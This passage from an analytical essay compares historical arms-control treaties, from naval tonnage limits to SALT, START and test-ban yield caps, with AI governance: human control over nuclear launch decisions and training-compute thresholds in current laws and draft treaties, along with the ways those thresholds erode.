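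France, Britain and the United States opposed the resolution, although its demand closely resembled their own 2022 pledge. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given on behalf of all three, they object that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and then repeat the pledge. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This seems plausible, since a government can interpret its own promise as it likes but has less control over a demand from the Assembly.

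The United States also objected more broadly to international rules on AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted against a companion resolution on military AI because it feared "a global governance regime". It had supported a similar text a year earlier. Britain and France did not oppose the companion resolution, so their objection was more specific to nuclear weapons.

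Russia called the nuclear resolution premature. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The complaint about definitions is fair, but it is less clear why it should stop a state from promising not to let software order a launch, which would be forbidden under any definition.

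Some of the other reservations conflicted. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text neglected the particular difficulties of keeping human control over nuclear weapons. Egypt, another supporter, regretted that the sponsors had made the text much less ambitious to try to win over the nuclear-armed states, which rejected it anyway. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage and disclose their command systems.

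Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the NPT Review Conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, so it left no agreed wording on AI. India moved closer to the existing pledges at the General Assembly that October. Its delegate, Manish Tewari, endorsed the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the Biden–Xi statement, this principle covers the decision but not the steps before it.

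The United States and China still disagreed widely about AI rules in general. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) describes a Security Council meeting that September where the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. Russia later won a committee vote for its own AI resolution, which expressly excludes military uses.

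### Risks outside the launch decision

AI can make nuclear war more likely even if it is kept out of nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of software authorized to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. The same satellites may also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. A government that suddenly lost them might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, even if the attacker had kept every promise about human control over nuclear weapons.

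Pledges on launch decisions also don't restrict software that looks for submarines. Submarines are the most secure part of most nuclear arsenals because a small vessel is hard to find in a large ocean. If AI and better sensors made them easy to find, a country could hope to destroy its enemy's weapons in a first strike, and the enemy might feel pressure to fire before losing them.

The Russian underwater drone Poseidon raises the separate question of what happens after a launch. It is nuclear-powered and can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean without a crew. In November 2025, an American delegate told the UN that Russia had tested it during that autumn's disarmament debate.

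Nobody steers a ballistic missile after launch either, but it follows a path that people set in advance and arrives in about half an hour. Estimates of Poseidon's speed vary, but even at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would need about two days to travel 5,000 kilometres. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so it has to do much of its own navigation, and its operators might be unable to recall it if the war ended on the first day.

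Russia could also send Poseidon out during a crisis and postpone the decision to detonate it, so the launch would not yet be a use of the weapon. A person might later decide and send a signal, or the drone's software might detonate the warhead when certain conditions were met. Russia has not explained publicly how this would work. A pledge of human control over "the decision to use" ought to cover the second case, but a government could argue that a human had already made the decision by choosing the conditions.

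### Could AI make false alarms less likely?

Extending the limit to early warning would close the largest gap, but it might make accidents more likely. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Software that better distinguished sunlight from rocket exhaust could have prevented the alarm.

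Opponents of AI in early warning can point to another false alarm, in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a working American warning computer, which then showed a large Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* claims that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic exercise contains everything that a real attack would. But American officers resolved the alarm by checking directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. An AI with its own connection to those stations could have made the same comparison, perhaps faster.

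However, the tape illustrates a problem with training such a system. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so engineers must train and test warning software largely on simulated attacks. RSIS researchers warn that a system could perform well in simulations and still fail in real operations. A model trained on exercises might be especially likely to mistake an exercise tape for a real attack.

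Because attacks are so rare, high accuracy is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a program judged the sensor data once a minute and wrongly reported an attack only once in a million judgements. It would still raise a false alarm about every two years, and so far all its alarms would have been false. People would have to keep overruling it, which automation bias makes difficult.

One compromise would allow AI to flag an alarm as possibly false but not to raise one. That would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, but nuclear-armed states might worry about missing a real attack. The RSIS researchers point out that an enemy could tamper with training data so that a model ignores particular threats.

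How much this matters depends on a country's nuclear weapons. A country that relies on missiles in silos may plan to launch them on warning, before incoming warheads can destroy them, which leaves its leader only minutes to decide. AI could give the leader more time by resolving conflicting signals sooner. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so its prime minister can wait to see whether an attack is real. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* observes that giving up silo-based missiles would therefore reduce the danger from false warnings, whatever software produced them.

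A ban on all AI in nuclear forces would be even harder to justify. It would rule out programs that predict when a missile part will fail, or that plan a cruise missile's route long before any conflict. Engineers and planners have time to check the results, and mistakes in them are much less likely to start a war.

### An easy promise that nobody can check

Leaders gave up very little by promising to keep the launch decision for themselves, because hardly anyone had asked them to hand it over to AI. Two American defence academics, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, did propose an AI-based automatic response system in 2019, but the US government did not adopt it.

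The Soviet Union came closest to automatic retaliation with Perimeter, which it introduced in the 1980s for fear that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. Once someone had activated it, Perimeter checked for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. If it found both, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. Later accounts suggest that the designers considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

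A state also has reasons to keep this promise even if its rivals break theirs, because keeping people in charge of its own weapons protects it from errors in its own software. Under a missile treaty, by contrast, a country that scraps its missiles becomes weaker if the other side cheats. The lack of verification is therefore easier to tolerate here. The incentive could weaken if a government came to believe, as Soviet leaders did, that an enemy might destroy its command system within minutes.

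Verification is close to impossible, since satellites can't see software. An inspector would have to read the code running on the command computers, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that a determined state could easily disguise what the code was for. No nuclear-armed state is likely to permit such an inspection, since it could reveal how to disable its command system. Even an inspector with full access could confirm only that a launch required an officer's approval, not whether that officer would ever overrule the computer.

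## Treaties that limit weapons by size and number

Many arms treaties limit things like tonnage, gun size, launchers or explosive yield because outsiders can check them. A satellite can photograph missile silos, and a naval attaché can estimate the size of a ship in harbour, but nobody outside a government can check who decides to launch its missiles. Designers can work precisely to these limits, and governments often spend more on whatever the treaty doesn't count. Navies did this most visibly under the treaties of 1922 to 1936, when they designed whole classes of ship around the limits.

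### Battleships capped, cruisers left open

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could hardly afford. Japan spent nearly a third of its national budget on its navy in 1921. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy to end their naval arms race.

The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and the size of each ship. The United States and the British Empire could each replace their fleets up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre (barrel width) above 16 inches. The treaty also limited the total tonnage and individual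 size of aircraft carriers.

All other warships had only a limit per ship, of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. France had refused to limit submarines, and Britain then refused a total for the smaller ships that hunted them. Each navy could therefore build as many cruisers as it could pay for. (Cruisers were fast, medium-sized ships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade.)

The maximum size for cruisers quickly became the normal size. A cruiser with 6-inch guns would probably lose to one with 8-inch guns, and building a smaller ship saved money but didn't free up tonnage for another, because total cruiser tonnage was not limited. France, Italy and several smaller naval powers had been building light cruisers with 6-inch guns. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) criticized the conference for creating "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although European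 navies' experience in the war gave no reason to build it. By the end of the decade, Britain, Japan and the United States all had cruisers of about 10,000 tons with eight to ten guns of roughly 8 inches.

A later history of these ships, *Treaty Cruiser*, describes the limit as both a maximum and a minimum for designs, and argues that a cruiser race replaced the battleship race. But it also notes that the US Navy had already spent two years designing such cruisers and had decided that nothing smaller was worth building for the Pacific. The treaty helped make the US Navy's preferred size the minimum for every navy, but it did not create the American demand.

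The method of measurement also affected design. "Standard displacement" meant the weight of a ship ready for war, with its crew and ammunition but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. USS Pensacola, one of the first American treaty cruisers, displaced 9,100 tons by this measure and about 11,500 tons fully loaded. Leaving out fuel was fair to navies that had to cross oceans, but it also let designers add fuel without using up any of the treaty limit. Armour did count, so designers who wanted speed and heavy guns used less of it. Parts of Pensacola's turrets had less than an inch of armour, too thin to stop a shell from another treaty cruiser.

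The treaty let each country build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, and reuse hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga. Each came to about 36,000 tons, which the US Navy justified by a clause allowing 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack. That clause was about rebuilding existing ships, so this was a generous reading. Japan also converted two large hulls. Within twenty years carriers had become more important than the battleships that had most worried the negotiators.

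### Closing the gaps in London

A 1927 conference in Geneva tried to set tonnage limits for smaller ships and failed. Three years later, the London Naval Treaty set them for the three largest navies. The figures below, in tons, come from the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| Type of ship | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
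|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty also limited the number of heavy cruisers, those with the larger guns, to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains that Britain received more light cruisers because it had an empire to patrol, while the United States wanted heavy ones to escort its battle fleet. The negotiators evidently considered a ton of heavy cruiser worth more than a ton of light cruiser, because they let the United States give up any of its last three heavy cruisers, of about 10,000 tons each, for 15,166 tons of light ones.

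The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards a country's carrier total. Japan was using this gap when it began building Ryujo in November 1929, a carrier meant to displace only about 8,000 tons. The London treaty, signed five months later, closed the gap by counting carriers of any size. During construction, the Japanese navy doubled the planned number of aircraft to 48, which required a second hangar on top of the first. This made Ryujo dangerously top-heavy, and it went back to the shipyard within about a year of entering service.

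The new treaty also had gaps. It exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan designed a torpedo boat to fit under that limit while carrying the weapons of a much larger vessel. One of these boats, Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and the Japanese navy responded by checking the stability of its whole fleet.

A more important gap was that only gun calibre separated light cruisers from heavy ones, so a "light" cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons. Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, and in 1931 it began building the Mogami class. Each ship had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre allowed for a light cruiser. The designers planned from the start for the navy to replace the five triple turrets with twin 8-inch turrets, and the navy did so from 1939. Each ship then had ten 8-inch guns and was a heavy cruiser. The United States and Britain responded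 to the Mogami class with large light cruisers of their own, so competition had moved down another tier.

This was conversion, but it did not break the treaty, because the limits had expired at the end of 1936. Japan's offence was to declare a weight of 8,500 tons for each ship when the design weight was about 9,500. The ships weighed more than 11,000 tons after repairs to their weak and unstable hulls. When British naval intelligence passed on the official figure in 1935, the Royal Navy's chief designer said the Japanese must be "building their ships out of cardboard or lying". They were lying, but the treaty gave Britain no right to measure the ships.

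Japan's earlier heavy cruisers of the Myoko class were also overweight, by about 1,000 tons or more, and so were Italy's Zara class. The Washington treaty defined any new warship above 10,000 tons, other than a carrier, as a capital ship, so these cruisers were legally in the same category as battleships. Some errors in weight were accidental, because designers had to estimate the weight of thousands of parts before building anything. The Americans saved too much weight on Pensacola and left 900 tons unused.

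### Japan leaves and the limits rise

According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because the treaty also restrained the Americans, who could build far more ships in an open race. Many of his fellow officers never accepted the lower ratio, and their view eventually prevailed. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the talks on a replacement.

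Britain, France and the United States then signed a treaty among themselves that allowed for Japan's absence. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, new capital ships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not agreed to the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not agree. The United States had designed its next battleships to take either size, much as Japan had done with its cruisers, and chose 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and was left with them. In 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building, the three governments used another escape clause to raise the limit on displacement from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan was building Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

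An escalator clause of this kind keeps a treaty from collapsing as soon as one country leaves, and that country can know in advance what it will lose by leaving. But the strictest limits then hold only as long as the least willing country accepts them.

The 1936 treaty handled the cruiser problem better. Until 1943, it banned building new heavy cruisers, light cruisers above 8,000 tons, and capital ships of between 10,000 and 17,500 tons. This left a wide gap between the largest permitted cruiser and the smallest permitted battleship of the usual kind, so a country could gain little by slightly exceeding a limit. Each government also had to tell the others a ship's main particulars at least four months before starting work on it. War began before it was clear how well these rules would last.

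### What the naval treaties saved

The battleship limits mostly did what the negotiators wanted, despite gaps in the treaties. According to Kansas State University, the Washington plan capped the three main fleets at about half the level that the General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body, had proposed. From the signing of the treaty until the end of 1936, the three largest navies together began only two new battleships, both British and both specifically permitted. Japan gave up plans for four ships of 47,500 tons with 18-inch guns.

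The tonnage that moved into cruisers was also much smaller than the tonnage saved on larger warships. The United States abandoned four of its six Lexington-class battlecruisers outright. At 43,500 tons each, they would have weighed about 174,000 tons, almost as much as all the heavy cruisers that the London treaty allowed it. It also cancelled six battleships of similar size. The Washington treaty was probably not the only reason, since Congress was reluctant to pay for the full programme anyway. Scharre and Lamberth credit the naval agreements with 14 years of arms limitation but count them as unsuccessful in the long term.

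### One missile, three warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles, known as SALT I, in May 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for five years. They could add submarine tubes, up to a ceiling, only by retiring older launchers. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and 656 launchers on submarines. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 on land and 740 or more on submarines, counting those under construction.

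The agreement did not limit warheads. A separate limit on warheads would hardly have mattered before about 1970, because a missile usually attacked one target. Both countries then developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile drop several warheads on separate targets. The agreement expressly allowed each side to modernise its missiles, so either could put a missile with several warheads into an old silo.

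The American Minuteman III carried three warheads. The United States put it in 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles:

- Before: 550 launchers × 1 warhead = 550 warheads
- After: 550 launchers × 3 warheads = 1,650 warheads

The count under SALT I was 550 in both cases. The change was even greater at sea, where the United States put Poseidon missiles, which typically carried ten warheads each, on 31 submarines with 16 tubes each. Those 496 launchers could then attack almost 5,000 targets.

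American estimates at the time put the strategic arsenals, including bombers, at about 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in 1972, and about 9,200 and 5,000 in 1979. SALT I did not cause this growth, since the Americans had begun fitting MIRVs two years before they signed it and Soviet engineers were developing their own. But the agreement did nothing to stop either programme, and because it froze the number of launchers, adding warheads became the obvious way to strengthen a missile force.

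The Soviet Union also built up to the limit on silo size. The two sides had agreed that a new silo could be only 10 to 15 per cent larger than the old one, and that neither would convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but they had not agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which used the silo space much more efficiently and carried six warheads. American critics called this a violation, but the Soviet Union had never accepted the definition of a heavy missile that the United States stated in 1972.

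Putting more warheads on each missile also made a first strike more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim still has 500. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Real attacks would be much messier, and submarines at sea would survive, but the incentive to strike first still grows even though neither side has added a launcher.

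Negotiators had discussed banning MIRVs. The United States proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet Union proposed banning production but not testing, which would have let it catch up with American technology. Neither side seems to have meant its proposal very seriously. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had led much of the American diplomacy, said he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs before the United States deployed them.

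### Counting warheads under START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads. Because a missile's nose cone hides its warheads, the treaty counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same agreed number. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads even if it carried only six. SALT I had not limited warheads, but under START a missile with ten warheads used up ten times as much of the warhead allowance as a missile with one.

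Bombers had more lenient rules. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as a single warhead, however many weapons it could hold. An American bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles normally counted as ten, though it could carry up to 20, and its Soviet equivalent counted as eight, though it could carry up to 16. Each country could therefore have well over 6,000 real weapons. The negotiators accepted this partly because bombers take hours to arrive, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack, so the lenient rules encouraged both sides to rely more on a less dangerous weapon.

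New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors could choose a missile and check the number. But every nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. For 20 American B-52 bombers with room for 20 cruise missiles each, the difference is large:

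| Method of counting | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Full load | 400 |
| START | 200 |
| New START | 20 |

The rule made some sense because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector who counted the weapons on board would have found none. The discount also did not set off a race to build bombers. New ones are extremely expensive, and the United States removed the nuclear equipment from some of its B-52s to stay within the limits. Each bomber still counted toward the limit of 700, and a gap in one count matters less when another limit covers the same weapon.

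Counting actual warheads had a different weakness, because both the United States and Russia could later add warheads to their missiles. The United States reduced its Minuteman III missiles to one warhead each, but it kept many of the spare warheads in storage, and some of the missiles could still carry three. Adding warheads takes time, and under New START inspectors had a reasonable chance of noticing. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, which left both countries legally free to load more warheads onto missiles they already had.

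### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not cover peaceful nuclear explosions, so a second treaty two years later set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions. Neither treaty came into force until 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976.

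Each side estimated the yields of the other's tests from seismic waves. An explosion's seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, but the magnitude at a given yield depends on the rock. American scientists knew the Nevada test site best, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that transmits them better. An explosion of the same yield therefore produced a magnitude about 0.35 higher there, though the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

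An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.8), or about 2.7, so a legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410. Government analysts corrected for the difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be, and a small change in it could make a legal test look like a violation.

Even a correction that was perfect on average would not have shown whether a particular test broke the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the errors are equally likely to go either way, half its tests will appear to exceed the limit. The two governments had foreseen some of this, and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The allowance was sensible, but it made the real limit less exact than the number in the treaty.

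From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Soviet officials denied them and accused the United States of exceeding the limit. Many seismologists thought the American charge rested on too small a correction, and in 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet record consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Under the treaty, the two countries would exchange geological data and the yields of past tests only after ratification. These data would have helped settle the dispute, but opponents of ratification said the limit could not be verified.

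The two governments broke the deadlock in 1988 by inviting each other's scientists to measure one explosion at each test site. The Americans buried a cable near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it, which gave an estimate of the explosion's size that relied less on distant seismic stations. New verification rules followed in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

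The threshold ended the huge underground explosions, which had reached about five megatons in 1971. It did less to stop the development of large warheads, because designers could test them at reduced yield and calculate their performance at full yield. In the 1980s the United States developed the W88, a submarine-launched warhead with an estimated yield of more than 450 kilotons, even though it could not legally test the warhead at full yield.

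### Choosing what to count

Each of these treaties limited a proxy for military power, and countries shifted their effort to whatever the treaty left unlimited. The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many at the maximum size. SALT I limited the number of launchers but not what each could deliver, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. The Washington treaty limited both the size and number of battleships, which gave negotiators far less trouble until Japan left.

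In 1972 American and Soviet negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see silos, while counting warheads required closer access. Baker notes that some of the two countries' treaties relied on satellites and presumably spies, and that they tried on-site inspections on intermediate-range missiles before extending them to the more important long-range ones. Closer inspection allowed later treaties to move from counting launchers to assigning each missile type an agreed number of warheads, and then to counting the warheads themselves. This change took almost forty years. By the time START was signed, each side had about 10,000 strategic warheads.

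A proxy can also become less accurate while everyone obeys the limit. A missile silo could represent several times as much destructive capacity in 1979 as in 1969. Similarly, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect AI models trained with a fixed amount of computing power to become more capable as algorithms improve.

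A treaty can still be better than none when the arms race moves to weapons whose numbers it does not limit. The main purpose of the Washington treaty was to save money, and a race in 10,000-ton cruisers was cheaper than one in 40,000-ton battleships. MIRVs, however, worked against one of the main purposes of SALT, because they gave each side more reason to fear a first strike.

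## Limits set by training compute and chip performance

Nobody can reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained. Legislators who want stricter rules for the most capable models therefore use training compute as a proxy for capability. American export controls use a related proxy, the speed of AI chips. Both proxies have quickly become less reliable, because developers now get more capability from each operation and chip designers slow down only the part of a chip that a rule measures.

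### Why regulators count operations

Models have generally become more capable as developers used more compute to train them. Developers also have to reserve and pay for thousands of chips in advance, so a regulator can apply a compute limit before the model exists. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

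Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

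The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months after Llama 3.1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's figure. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 did better on most of the tests it ran on both models.

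### Tiers in law and in draft treaties

Llama 3.1 is above the line in European law and below the lines in California and New York.

| Rule | Line, in FLOP | What applies above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report before release and report critical safety incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework |
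| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, from January 2027 |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 | Report the training run in advance and get approval |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 | Ban on training new models |

The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can put a model below it in the upper tier or change the threshold. The Commission can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

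California's law gives the state less discretion. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. None of the three laws limits the size of the models a company can train.

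The MIRI draft agreement, published in November 2025, would cap training compute at 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 used 38 times that much, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the ceiling. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. For a new model between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show an international body its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. The body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement yet.

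The MIRI draft resembles an earlier one in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which also bans models above 10^24 FLOP but starts regulating them at 10^21. Miotti's text defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but much faster to process, so on a literal reading the treaty would not count most training operations. The MIRI draft avoids this by converting operations to a 16-bit equivalent or counting them all, whichever gives the higher total. California also counts integer operations.

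### Better algorithms

Language models, like image recognition models, need less compute each year to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, that the requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach today would take 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, two years later.

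This estimate is quite uncertain. Ho's group found that the required compute halves roughly every eight months, but their data were consistent with a halving time of five to 14 months. Over two years, a requirement of 10^25 FLOP would shrink to about 3 × 10^24 at the slow end and 4 × 10^23 at the fast end. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued later that year that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs, and that small models have improved more slowly. If they are right, a low compute threshold would erode more slowly than a high one.

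Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold on its own.

Miotti's treaty addresses this by holding a conference at least once a year to review the threshold. But the MIRI draft proposed the same ceiling two years later. By then, at a threefold gain in efficiency each year, 10^24 FLOP would have produced as much capability as 9 × 10^24 FLOP had in 2023. Lowering the threshold indefinitely doesn't work either. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips it uses as its unit of computing power, unmonitored. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After two and a half years of threefold annual gains, one H100 could do the equivalent work in the same time, and eventually ordinary home computers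 could too.

The draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient. This is far more intrusive than limiting the size of training runs, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. But their argument for it is hard to reject if the aim is a permanent ceiling on capability, because if only the size of training runs were limited, developers could still raise capability by making training more efficient.

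### Training after the main run

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. The formula above covers only pre-training, so an outsider who applies it to a model's size and the length of its training text can underestimate total training compute, perhaps badly. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

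California's law and the EU both count reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards their thresholds, but this later training can add a lot of capability for little compute. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements in 2023 and found that most raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning a model typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

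A law with a training-compute threshold between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would probably have put GPT-5, the more capable model, in the lower tier. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months before GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures. Epoch explained that OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster through reinforcement learning than by pre-training another very large one. It expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because companies would soon scale up reinforcement learning as well.

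If a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can also do the later training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore modify Llama using more compute than it takes to put a new model in the EU's upper tier, and still not count as its provider. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to close this gap.

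### Compute spent on answers

Training compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. This mattered less before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1's score on a mathematics exam kept rising as the model spent longer on each question.

Run-time compute can partly replace training compute. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute on each answer. On suitable tasks, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, might perform like one trained with 9 × 10^25. The method works best for problems such as mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

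The cost provides some protection, because a company with millions of users can't easily pay a hundred times more for every reply. But somebody who needs a single working cyberattack could afford it, and regulators worry most about this kind of user. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring.

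### Copying a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model gets much of the benefit of the larger model's training, but its compute total doesn't include that training.

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also used about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's own worked answers, to train several smaller models. One was built on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and DeepSeek reported that the new model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. Assuming a guessed average of 5,000 tokens per example, one pass through the examples would have taken 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Alibaba's original training had taken roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the distillation would have added about 0.02 per cent.

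The larger model's owner doesn't have to agree. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models for this purpose.

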